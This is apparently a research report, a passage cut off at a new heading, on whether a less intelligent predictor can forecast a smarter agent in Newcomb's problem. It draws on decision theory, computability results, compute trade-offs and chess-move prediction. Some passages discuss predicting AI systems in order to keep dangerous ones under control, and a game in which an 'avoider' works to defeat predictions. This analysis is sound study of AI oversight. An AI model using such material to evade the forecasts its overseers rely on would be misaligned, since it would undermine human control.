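# Predicting a More Intelligent Agent with More Time, Computation, Data or Earlier Access

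## Newcomb's problem and the argument that a smarter agent cannot be predicted

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In it, a person's payoff depends on somebody else's earlier prediction of what that person would do. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Philosophers have mostly used it to argue about what makes a choice rational. The problem also depends on somebody being able to predict the choice, and many people doubt that this would be possible if the chooser were smarter than the predictor.

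On the opposing view, prediction depends on more than intelligence. A less intelligent predictor might compensate with more time, more computation, more data about the agent, or access to the agent before it decides. In what follows, the predictor is the person, program or institution that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast, and the target is that agent.

### The boxes and the payoffs

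Neal (2026) sets out the rules in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The target walks into a facility where the predictor examines them and perhaps looks up their history. The predictor then forecasts whether the target will take only an opaque box (one-boxing) or both that box and a transparent one that always holds $1,000 (two-boxing). The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves it empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The target then sits down to think, with ample time and with paper and pencil, before choosing. The target knows these rules and how often the predictor is right. Nothing the target does at this stage can change what the opaque box holds.

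| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Target takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Target takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers argue that people who take only the opaque box usually get a million dollars, while people who take both usually get a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers about the puzzle. Eighty-nine readers favoured the opaque box, 37 favoured both, and five proposed some form of cheating. The other 17 rejected the question, 13 because they thought its conditions impossible or inconsistent and four because they thought the predictor could not exist.

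### How good the predictor has to be

Let p be the probability that the predictor forecasts correctly, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Evidential decision theory ranks each action by the payoff to expect given that one has taken it. The two expected values are:

- opaque box only: p × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000, which simplifies to (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

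One-boxing comes out ahead when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which rearranges to 2,000,000 × p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the comparison is $900,000 against $101,000. Even at 51% it is $510,000 against $491,000.

This threshold is very low. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives it as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. Raising the amount in the transparent box to $100,000 would raise the threshold only to 0.55. Lewis concluded that a very imperfect replica of the target would do as a predictor, and that the most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, whose own choice serves as the forecast. In that version, the predictor does not have to be smarter than the target.

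The predictor does need some information about the individual, though. Suppose 90% of all targets take one box and a predictor forecasts one-boxing every time. It is right 90% of the time overall, but it is wrong about every two-boxer. The p in the calculation has to hold for both groups, and Lewis's formula uses the average of the two accuracies, which here is one half, so this predictor is not accurate enough. The target's choice is a single bit, and the predictor needs only a small fraction of that bit. If the two choices are equally common, forecasts that are right 50.05% of the time carry less than a millionth of a bit about each choice.

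Causal decision theorists reject this calculation. They rank actions by what the actions cause, and taking one box does not cause the million to be there. If q is the target's probability that the opaque box is full, then one-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The two theories therefore begin to disagree when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. Lewis held the causal view and would have taken both boxes however reliable the predictor was. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks he misjudged people and that many would still take one. Which theory is right doesn't matter here, since both camps can accept that a predictor of modest skill is possible.

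A well-informed target can break one condition of Newcomb's problem, that the predictor's accuracy holds for this target given everything the target knows. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Nearly all philosophy students in the story take both boxes, and the contestant knows it. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, so the oracle's 99% success rate gives her no reason to leave the thousand behind. The oracle still predicted her choice correctly, but she no longer faces Newcomb's problem.

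### What "more intelligent" means

Intelligence here means how well an agent solves a wide range of problems with a given amount of time, computation and data. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six families of definition and reports that no definition is widely accepted. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes some definitions that mention only achieving goals in many environments and others based on making the best use of limited resources, including time.

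The benchmark paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) supports the resource-relative reading. It defines intelligence as efficiency and lists data, time, compute and risk among the resources that an intelligent system economises on. It then combines them all into one number, the count of actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter object that people do not normally judge a thing's intelligence relative to the resources it consumes.

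This choice matters because if extra computation counts as extra intelligence, a predictor that out-computes the target is by definition the more intelligent party, and the claim that a less intelligent predictor can win with more computation is false by definition. Keeping intelligence and resources separate leaves a factual question about how far one can substitute for the other. Counting computation as intelligence would also settle only part of the question, because a diary of the target's past choices isn't intelligence under any definition.

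Some writers go further and define intelligence as the ability to predict. Chen finds this family of definitions the most promising, but adds that an intelligent agent must also be able to benefit from its predictions. Even if that is right, these definitions concern prediction in general. A physicist may predict most things better than her husband does, but he may still be better at predicting what she will order for dinner.

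### The argument from Deep Blue

The doubt about predicting smarter agents comes from a problem in fiction writing, which is that an author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction author, once tried to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned him down with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to a passage reproduced in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*.

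Arbital, an online wiki on AI alignment, turned the thought into a rule. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997, a score that the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* record. The argument goes like this:

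1. Suppose a person can name, in any chess position, the exact move Deep Blue would make.
2. That person can sit down at a board and make the named move every time.
3. Somebody who always makes Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than this person does, so the person cannot name its moves after all.

Deep Blue's programmers therefore gave up their ability to foresee its moves by making it better at chess than they were. The argument applies only to complicated domains. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult already knows the best play, so a superhuman player would have no surprising good moves to find.

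The people who make this argument add that it applies to an agent's moves and not to outcomes. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they could not predict the moves that the chess program Stockfish 17 would make against them, but could easily predict that it would win. Yudkowsky gave an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot guess a single turn, yet he is confident about where the car will end up, because he knows what his friend wants and trusts his friend's ability to do it. One commenter on that post saw no mystery in this, since anyone can forecast the temperature of a room with a thermostat without forecasting when the heating will switch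 on.

Arbital illustrates the distinction with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. A person assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The person then has identical expectations about the two players on any single turn, but different expectations about the game. If Deep Blue makes a move they thought unlikely, they conclude that they missed something, whereas they conclude that an unlikely move by RandomBlue is a blunder. Their confidence that Deep Blue will win therefore doesn't come from adding up guesses about its moves.

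The predictor in Newcomb's problem has to forecast the agent's move and can't simply infer the result from the agent's goal. Knowing that the agent wants money doesn't help, because one-boxers and two-boxers both want money but disagree about how to get it.

But the choice in Newcomb's problem is an unusual move, made only once and between two options. The Deep Blue argument depends on having to predict the exact move in every position. When Deep Blue's king is in check and there is only one legal reply, any beginner can name that reply with certainty without being any better at chess. Likewise, a predictor can foresee that a brilliant target will take one box without gaining any of the target's intelligence. Some choices are harder to predict than others, and the Deep Blue argument does not show that every choice a smart agent makes is hard to predict.

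### Who holds that smarter agents are unpredictable

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offers the boldest version, a proof by contradiction that covers all of a superintelligence's decisions. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition.

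The proof infers, without enough support, that anyone who can foresee a decision is as smart as whoever made it. A commenter under the forum post *more on predicting agents* starts from the same intuition, that whoever can predict you must be at least as intelligent because they can do what you would do, but then gives a counterexample. Bob may foresee exactly what Alice will do, think her strategy is worse than his own, and lose to her. He can predict her strategy but lacks the separate skill of recognising that it is worth copying.

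The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he grants that better-than-random statistical forecasts remain possible. Newcomb's problem needs only such a forecast. A reader could accept the entire proof and still believe in a predictor that is right about superintelligent agents 51% of the time, which is enough for the two decision theories to recommend different choices. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but he gives no measurements for it. Unpredictability also doesn't require greater intelligence. A random number generator has no intelligence and is harder to predict than any chess program, and Yampolskiy himself quotes a remark from Arbital that a system less intelligent than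 a human overall could still baffle humans by searching among options that they handle badly.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of AI systems that reason before they answer, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes," according to The Star's *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024). His evidence was that the best chess programs are unpredictable to the best human players. The article also gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol surprised the experts. In both examples, people are watching a board and guessing in real time.

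Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the most developed version of this argument in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest. They think "the prediction problem", their name for the task of forecasting what an AI system will do, is more basic than the problem of giving AI systems good values, because nobody can tell whether a system has good values without some forecast of how it will behave. They suspect that intelligence and predictability trade off against each other, and their argument for this is based on self-prediction. They claim that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will come out before it has deliberated. If someone had a fairly simple procedure for forecasting whether a particular AI system will do harm, that system, if sufficiently intelligent, could run the procedure on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance.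 Since it can't do that, they conclude that no such procedure exists.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make concessions that greatly limit what their argument could imply for Newcomb's problem. They accept that an outside observer who knew someone's brain in enough detail could in principle predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. They also accept that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, since people routinely predict their own behavior with fair confidence. And the argument requires the prediction procedure to be simpler than the system it predicts, because otherwise the system might not be able to run it. They consider a predictor that is "stupid but complex", using more computation than the target without being intelligent itself. They don't rule this out, but they set it aside because nobody has shown that such a predictor exists.

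They have further reasons for distrusting probabilistic forecasts. One is that a forecast on which human survival depends should have a provable margin of error. Another is the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result in cybernetics, which holds that anything that controls a system must in effect contain a model of it. They infer that a predictor good enough to keep a dangerous AI under control would be as complex as the AI, and perhaps as dangerous. These are serious worries for somebody deciding whether to switch on a powerful machine, but they concern how much accuracy is enough and what is needed to achieve it. A forecaster who only has to beat 0.5005 can tolerate a wide margin of error.

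### The premise of equal resources

A commenter on Arbital's page on Vinge's principle asks whether a person could work through Deep Blue's program by hand, on paper, one line at a time, until it yields the move. The commenter admits that this would take an unfeasible amount of time and wonders whether the point is merely philosophical. It has more than philosophical interest because it shows which step of the argument fails. The person would learn Deep Blue's exact move without any talent for chess, but would not play as well as Deep Blue, because they would run out of time in every game. Someone who can predict the target's moves can play as well as the target only if they can predict each move as fast as the target makes it.

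Arbital's page partly acknowledges this when it says that whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". With machine aid, a novice could run a second copy of the program on the same position and read off the move. A defender of the principle can reply that the novice and the machine together are as strong as Deep Blue, so no weaker player has predicted a stronger one. That reply is fair for a second copy running at full speed, but it doesn't work for the person with the paper, who is hopeless at chess under any reasonable time limit and still gets the move right.

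The chess example also leaves out the possibility that the predictor knows something about the target that the target's opponents don't, because both players see the whole board. The argument shows, roughly, that an agent cannot reliably name every move of a better agent when both have the same time, computation and information. That is hard to dispute, but very little follows from it about a predictor who has more of any of the three. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor gets to examine the target, while the target can't see into the box. Nozick, in the commentary that Gardner printed, suggested picturing the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains before forecasting what they will do. The student would not need to be brighter than the people in the study.

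Lewis pointed out that the forecast need not come before the choice, provided the choice has no influence on it. If the organisers wait for the calculation to finish before paying out the million, a predictor working by hand can take as long as it needs.

*more on predicting agents* uses a simple model to separate some of the factors that affect prediction. The target acts according to a polynomial of degree k, and the predictor fits polynomials to what it observes. If the predictor can only represent polynomials of degree lower than k, it will usually make mistakes somewhere. If it can represent degree k, it can match the target perfectly after observing k + 1 distinct points. The predictor's computing speed relative to the target's could also matter. The post presents this as one way to think about relative intelligence, but the degree a predictor can represent, the number of points it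 observes and its relative speed are all different from the ability to solve a wide range of problems.

Leaving aside targets that set out to make predictions false, a less intelligent predictor could have four kinds of advantage:

- More time and computation. The predictor spends more steps working out the choice than the target spends making it. The most direct way to use them is simulation, which means running the target's decision procedure, or a copy of it, to see what it outputs.
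- A record of the target's behaviour. The predictor knows what this target, or others like it, did in similar situations, and expects more of the same.
- Input control, the predictor's power to choose what the target sees, hears or is asked. One of Gardner's correspondents objected that no predictor could foresee every light signal that will reach the target's eyes, and a predictor who designs the room has far fewer signals to foresee.
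- Earlier access. The predictor examines the target, or acts on it, before the target decides. How much this helps depends partly on the lead time, the interval between the predictor's last useful information about the target and the moment the prediction is needed, because a target with a long interval ahead of it has more chances to change its mind.

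## More time and more computation

The simplest way to predict a computer program is to run it first. Suppose a program will face Newcomb's two boxes at noon and think for ten minutes before choosing. A predictor who has a copy of the program, and knows what it will see, can start the copy at 11:45, read its answer at 11:55, and then fill the opaque box or leave it empty. A predictor who gets the copy only at 11:55 can still do this before noon with a computer that runs the program more than twice as fast.

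If the target takes T steps to decide, the simulation needs c steps for each of them, and the predictor's computer does r steps a second, then the simulation takes c × T / r seconds. The predictor has to start at least that long before it needs the prediction. This time does not depend on how intelligent the predictor is. The simulation has to receive the same inputs as the target and, if the target's software draws random numbers, the same random numbers.

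When the target is software, anyone with the file and enough spare hardware can predict it by running a copy early. The copy is as intelligent as the original, but the predictor contributes only a computer and an early start. Such a person can be the "stupid but complex" predictor that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside.

### What the time hierarchy theorem rules out

A predictor might hope to get the answer with less work than the target puts in. The time hierarchy theorem, a result in computational complexity theory, shows that no method can do this for every program. The theorem is usually put as a claim about problems, that computers can solve more of them when they have substantially more time. The same argument applies to prediction:

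1. Suppose a program S can take any program that finishes within some time limit and work out, in a small fraction of that limit, whether it will output 1 or 0.
2. Write a second program, D. Given the text of some program, D uses S to forecast what that program will output when it reads its own text, and then D outputs the opposite.
3. D does little beyond running S, so D also finishes within the limit, and S ought to forecast it correctly.
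4. Give D its own text. D outputs the opposite of whatever S forecasts about it, so S gets D wrong.

The theorem doesn't rule out shortcuts for individual programs, and many have obvious ones. A program that counts to a billion and then takes one box needs a billion steps to run, but anyone can predict its choice by reading the code. The theorem also doesn't rule out a predictor that does slightly more work than the target. Aaronson (2013) notes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that the theorem is close to tight. Some program can simulate every n²-step program in about n^2.0001 steps, and the theorem forbids only doing it in significantly fewer than n². These exponents leave out constant factors, so a real simulator may be several times slower than the program it runs.

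Aaronson argues that computational difficulty can't prevent one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, because Alice needs only "a bit more computational power" than Bob has. He is replying to people who find it reassuring that forecasting a choice might take as much computation as making it. Alice has to hide her prediction from Bob, who could otherwise defy it, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open after he chooses. In the rest of his essay on free will, Aaronson ignores computational obstacles and asks whether Alice could ever gather enough information about Bob to predict him.

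### Finding the program by brute force

Most predictors don't have the target's program and see only what it does. Suppose a target faces the boxes every day, and the predictor records a 1 if it takes one box and a 0 if it takes both. After n days, the predictor has a string of n digits and must predict the next digit. Shane Legg analysed this problem in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), where the target can be any program that prints an endless string of 0s and 1s. By his definition, a predictor has learned a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point.

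The proof of his Lemma 6.2 gives a predictor that needs no insight into the target at all. After n digits, it works like this:

1. List every program that is at most n bits long.
2. Run each of them for 2^(n+1) steps.
3. Keep the programs that have printed at least n + 1 digits and whose first n digits match the record.
4. Put the survivors in order, with shorter programs first and alphabetical order within each length.
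5. Predict the next digit that the first survivor printed. If there are no survivors, predict 1.

If the target keeps taking one box on two days and both on the third, the record is 110110110 and so on. Once the record is long enough, the list will include a short program that prints 110 repeatedly. That program will pass every check, and its next digit becomes the forecast.

After 20 choices there are 2^21 − 1 programs (about 2.1 million) to run for 2^21 steps each, or about 4.4 × 10^12 steps in total. Each further choice quadruples that total.

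| Choices on record | Steps for the next prediction | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 × 10^6 | 4 thousandths of a second |
| 20 | 4.4 × 10^12 | 73 minutes |
| 30 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 146 years |
| 40 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 153 million years |

The method works because the target is itself one of the programs. Suppose the target is m bits long and, from some point on, prints its nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps. Once n has passed both that point and m, the target is always on the list, finishes in time and matches the record. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order. Each of them can cause at most one more wrong prediction, because step 3 permanently drops any program that contradicts the record. After the last of these mistakes, the predictor is always right.

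Legg measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A single short, fixed program can eventually learn to predict a sequence of any complexity, provided the target generates it fast enough. The target may take twice as long over each digit as over the one before, and Legg adds that an even faster-growing limit, such as 2^(2^n), would also work.

This predictor is very unintelligent in the sense used here, because it achieves almost nothing with an ordinary amount of computation. It also exposes a gap in Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument from self-prediction. Legg's procedure is very simple, but it takes far more steps than the target can take before deciding, so even a very intelligent target can't run it on itself to learn its choice in advance.

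### Every predictor has a sequence that beats it

Legg also proved a result in the other direction, Lemma 3.3. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor on the record so far and prints the opposite of its forecast. The predictor is wrong about this sequence every time, although the program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor. Forecasting in probabilities doesn't help much, because the program can estimate which digit the predictor gives a lower probability and print that one. The predictor then gives the correct digit a probability of at most about 50%.

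The brute-force predictor also fails on some sequence, even though it learns every sequence that can be computed quickly enough. Both results hold because the program that generates the failing sequence is too slow for the lemma to cover. To print its next digit, that program must first run the predictor, which takes roughly 4^(n+1) steps, and the lemma allows only 2^n. A predictor allowed more steps would learn this sequence too, but a still slower program would defeat that predictor. Each time, the side that computes for longer wins. The program isn't cleverer than the predictor, since it only repeats the predictor's work and flips one digit.

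If the target's running time is unlimited, more computation is no longer enough. Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of n bits or fewer, however slow, but it must contain the number of those programs that never stop printing. It runs all programs of n bits or fewer until that many have printed enough digits, then ignores the rest. Without the number, it could never distinguish a slow program from one that has stopped printing for good. The number takes about n bits to write down, and Legg proved (Theorem 4.3) that a predictor much shorter than n bits cannot learn all these sequences, even with unlimited computation and data. The organisers of a Newcomb's problem can avoid this difficulty by giving the target a deadline.

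Legg's last theorem limits how far anyone could meet Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's demand for a provable margin of error. For any complexity above a threshold that he puts at around 1,000 bits, mathematicians working in any fixed formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity. The theorem concerns targets without a time limit, so it doesn't affect the brute-force predictor.

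### How long "eventually" takes

Legg's predictor has no record to work from if the target faces the boxes only once. Even with a long record, nobody can tell in general whether the predictor has made its last mistake. If the target's program is 20 bits long, which is less than three characters of ordinary text, up to two million programs may come before it on the predictor's list, and each could cause a wrong prediction. A one-kilobyte program is still tiny, but it has about 8,000 bits and doesn't enter the list until the target has made about 8,000 choices.

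The required computation becomes impossible long before that. Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations in its history. The target is allowed 2^n steps, which exceeds that limit once n is greater than 400, so Legg's lemma covers every sequence that anything in the universe could generate. But the predictor's own computation exceeds the limit after only 199 choices.

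Partial knowledge of the target greatly reduces the computation that a brute-force search requires. If a predictor knows the target's whole program except for 20 yes-or-no settings, it has about a million candidates to run. At one second each, a single computer can run them all in 12 days. Each further unknown setting doubles the work, so brute force can fill in small gaps in what the predictor knows, but it is impractical when the predictor knows almost nothing about the target.

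A newer result puts a number on "eventually". Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, considers all predictors that are primitive recursive, which means roughly that every loop in the program has a fixed number of repetitions before it starts. This is a huge class, and some of its members take astronomically long to run. Leshem's superpredictor numbers them all, brings them in one at a time, gives each a weight that shrinks with its past errors, and forecasts with the weighted average. After N rounds, its expected number of errors exceeds that of predictor number e by at most

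e(e + 1)/2 + √N × (ln[(e + 1)(e + 2)] + 0.43).

For predictor number 10, this comes to at most 586 extra errors in 10,000 rounds (5.9%) and 5,365 in a million rounds (0.5%). But even a short program can be far down the list. If the list orders programs by length, a 20-bit program is around number one million, and the superpredictor doesn't start using it until about round 500 billion.

Leshem also shows that the superpredictor can't be primitive recursive. No computable predictor can do as well as all computable predictors, because for any candidate there is a sequence on which its expected error rate is at least a third while another predictor makes no errors. As in Legg's results, a predictor can master a whole class of opponents only if it is outside that class.

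### Targets that react to the predictions

The targets discussed so far do not react to the predictor. Hibbard extended Legg's result to a target that tries to make predictions about its choices false, which he calls an evader and this report calls an avoider. In each round, the predictor and the avoider each name a digit, knowing everything the other did in earlier rounds. The predictor wins if the digits match, and the avoider wins if they differ.

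Hibbard's Proposition 1 applies to any increasing, computable limit f(n) on the number of steps a player may have used by round n. For every such limit, some predictor eventually wins every round against any avoider that stays within the limit, and some avoider does the same against any predictor that stays within it.

The winning predictor works much like Legg's. It runs every avoider program up to length n, feeds each one its own past predictions, keeps the programs that reproduce the real avoider's choices, and predicts the next choice of the first program that remains. The winning avoider is the same program with its answers reversed. The two results are consistent because each winner needs far more than f(n) steps, so it isn't among the opponents the other is guaranteed to beat.

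Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race in computing resources, in which a side that can simulate all its possible opponents always wins. (In 1966, David Lewis and Jane Richardson had already discussed predictors and avoiders who compete over how much they can calculate.) The exception is true randomness, because a player who flips a fair coin wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does. A player who uses a pseudo-random formula will still lose to an opponent with enough computation to work out the formula.

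Since these champions would take far too many resources to build, Hibbard also ran the game with simple programs that use lookup tables to record the opponent's behavior. Table size represented computing resources. Both sides usually started with tables of the same size, and a side's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually got all the memory and kept it. When Hibbard made random choices more frequent, neither side could keep all the memory.

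The rules of this experiment give memory to the winner, so a lucky streak could have started the loser's decline. But the loser never recovered, which suggests that having the larger table did lead to winning more rounds. The stabilising effect of random choices also supports this, because a larger table doesn't help against an opponent who acts at random. This is only modest evidence about real predictors, since both sides were very simple programs that differed only in memory.

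### How much computation makes up for how much skill

Researchers have measured the trade-off between skill and computation most carefully in AI systems, where they can vary training computation separately from inference, the computation the finished model uses on each problem. Training largely determines how well a model performs with a given amount of inference, and that performance is close to what intelligence means here.

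*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared groups of language models on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens (short chunks of text) of inference, while models with a tenth as much training needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The increase in computation may be even smaller, because models with less training also tend to be smaller, and smaller models use less computation per token.

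This agrees with a rule of thumb that Villalobos and Atkinson proposed in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, they expected that developers could cut either training or inference compute tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold.

A few years earlier, Andy Jones had found nearly the same trade-off in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), he trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches ahead through possible moves. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times more training made up for about fifteen times less search during play, until there was no search left to cut.

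Jones also found that a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the games. He compares this to a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, the highest of the three is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins two times out of three. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that other researchers later found that skill grows with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago.

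Searching through many possible solutions can sometimes make up for a language model's smaller size. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) let a model with 3 billion parameters search this way on mathematics problems and compared it with a model 135 times larger that answered each problem once. The small model scored 75.6% against 71.4% on a set of 500 problems, and 30.0% against 23.3% on a harder competition, AIME 2024. Its training took less than a two-hundredth of the computation used to train the large model, and its inference took slightly less computation than the large model's, even with the search. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so the second result is a difference between nine correct answers and seven.

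A still smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, beat the large one on the 500 problems when it had a big enough search budget, but got only three of the 30 competition problems right. That fits an earlier result in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), where extra inference let a small model beat one 14 times larger for the same total computation, but only on problems where the small model already had some success.

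If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, use this formula to work out how large a model to train when it will get many attempts. A 1-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. Those 70 attempts give the small model a 97% chance of at least one correct answer if it is right 5% of the time, but only a 7% chance if it is right 0.1% of the time. Roberts and colleagues find that it is usually best to train a much smaller model for much longer than developers would otherwise choose, though all the models they tested had fewer than a billion parameters.

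In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the scores from extra inference also level off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training do better at every inference budget. How well extra inference can substitute for training also depends on the task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, the second with nine times as much training. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench.

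Some training takes much more computation than the inference it replaces. In charts that Toby Ord examined, 100 times more inference raised AIME scores from about 20% to about 80%. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, would need 10,000 times more computation for the same improvement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that it is hard to draw strong conclusions from these charts, because they have no numbers on their horizontal axes and only a few data points.

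A serious problem with applying any of the language-model results to prediction is that a predictor can't check its forecast before the target chooses. Repeated attempts are valuable when somebody can recognise the right answer among them. Roberts and colleagues count a model as successful if any of its attempts is right. Liu and colleagues used a second model to score the steps of each solution, and when that scorer was poor, searching sometimes did worse than a simple majority vote. A predictor in Newcomb's problem could guess one box and then both, and be certain that one guess was right, but this would be useless because it has to act on a single forecast.

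### Why matching the target's strength is not enough

The exchange rates also measure how well a system performs, but a predictor could perform exactly as well as its target and still make different choices. For example, two students who each score 70% on a test may have got different questions wrong. In chess, researchers can measure how much the choices differ, because they have programs of every strength and records of hundreds of millions of human games.

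*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether chess programs could predict the moves of amateurs. Websites weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how many moves ahead it searches, but this doesn't make it play like a weak human. Versions with different limits matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and the strongest version was the best predictor even of weak players. Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, reached 46%.

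The researchers then built Maia, which has a similar design to Leela but learned from human games. They trained a separate version for each band of player ratings, using 12 million games per band. Maia matched up to about 53% of moves, and each version best predicted players near the level it was trained on. Letting Maia search ahead made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points, as the search found better moves that amateurs often don't play.

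A method that uses much less computation can also predict moves without looking for good ones. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a system that sorts players into seven skill levels and learns, for each level, which moves tend to follow which sequences of earlier moves. Its predictions were up to 39.1% more accurate than the benchmark method's.

A predictor's similarity to its target can matter more than the predictor's own strength. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that Stockfish searching 11 half-moves ahead chose the same move as Stockfish searching 15 ahead in 69% of positions. The strongest version of Leela, a superhuman player with a different design, agreed with the deeper Stockfish in only 47%.

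A predictor can often anticipate a chess program's move with less computation than the program uses. In *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, Ernst Heinz (1999) tracked two chess programs as they searched deeper and deeper. When they went from 13 to 14 half-moves in opening positions, Crafty changed its preferred move about 20% of the time and DarkThought nearly 13%. The shallower search therefore matched the deeper search's choice about 80% and 87% of the time. That is far more accurate than a Newcomb predictor needs to be, and it is consistent with Vinge's principle, which concerns predicting every move exactly. The misses would be hard to foresee, because across all the positions he tested, 30% to 50% of the new choices were moves that the program had never ranked first at any shallower depth.

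A language model asked to forecast its own behaviour has the same abilities as its target, but it can still forecast badly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers showed models the exact test questions and asked how often their own answers would flip. The forecasts had a correlation of only 0.20 with what the models then did. Using the average behaviour of other models as the forecast gave a correlation of 0.37. Asking a model for a forecast is a different task from simulating its behaviour by running it on the questions.

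General ability helps in predicting another model's behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that a stronger model, Qwen, predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself did, after both had trained on examples. Ability seemed to matter at least as much as being the same model. A less intelligent predictor that can't run the target is therefore at a disadvantage, and needs to compensate with some other advantage.

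Computation can be part of that if the predictor uses it to work out what the target would do. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), researchers started with a network that imitates human players and added a search for good moves, with a penalty for straying far from the network's predictions of human play. Plain search had made Maia's predictions worse, but this combination predicted human moves in chess and Go better than the imitation network alone. It also won more than 85% of its games against that network. The search improved the predictions only because the researchers already had a model of how people play, built from records of human games.

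## Records of the target's past behaviour

A predictor who can't run the target and has hardly any computing power can still predict it well from a record of its past behaviour. The method can be simple enough to carry out by hand.

### Guessing the next key

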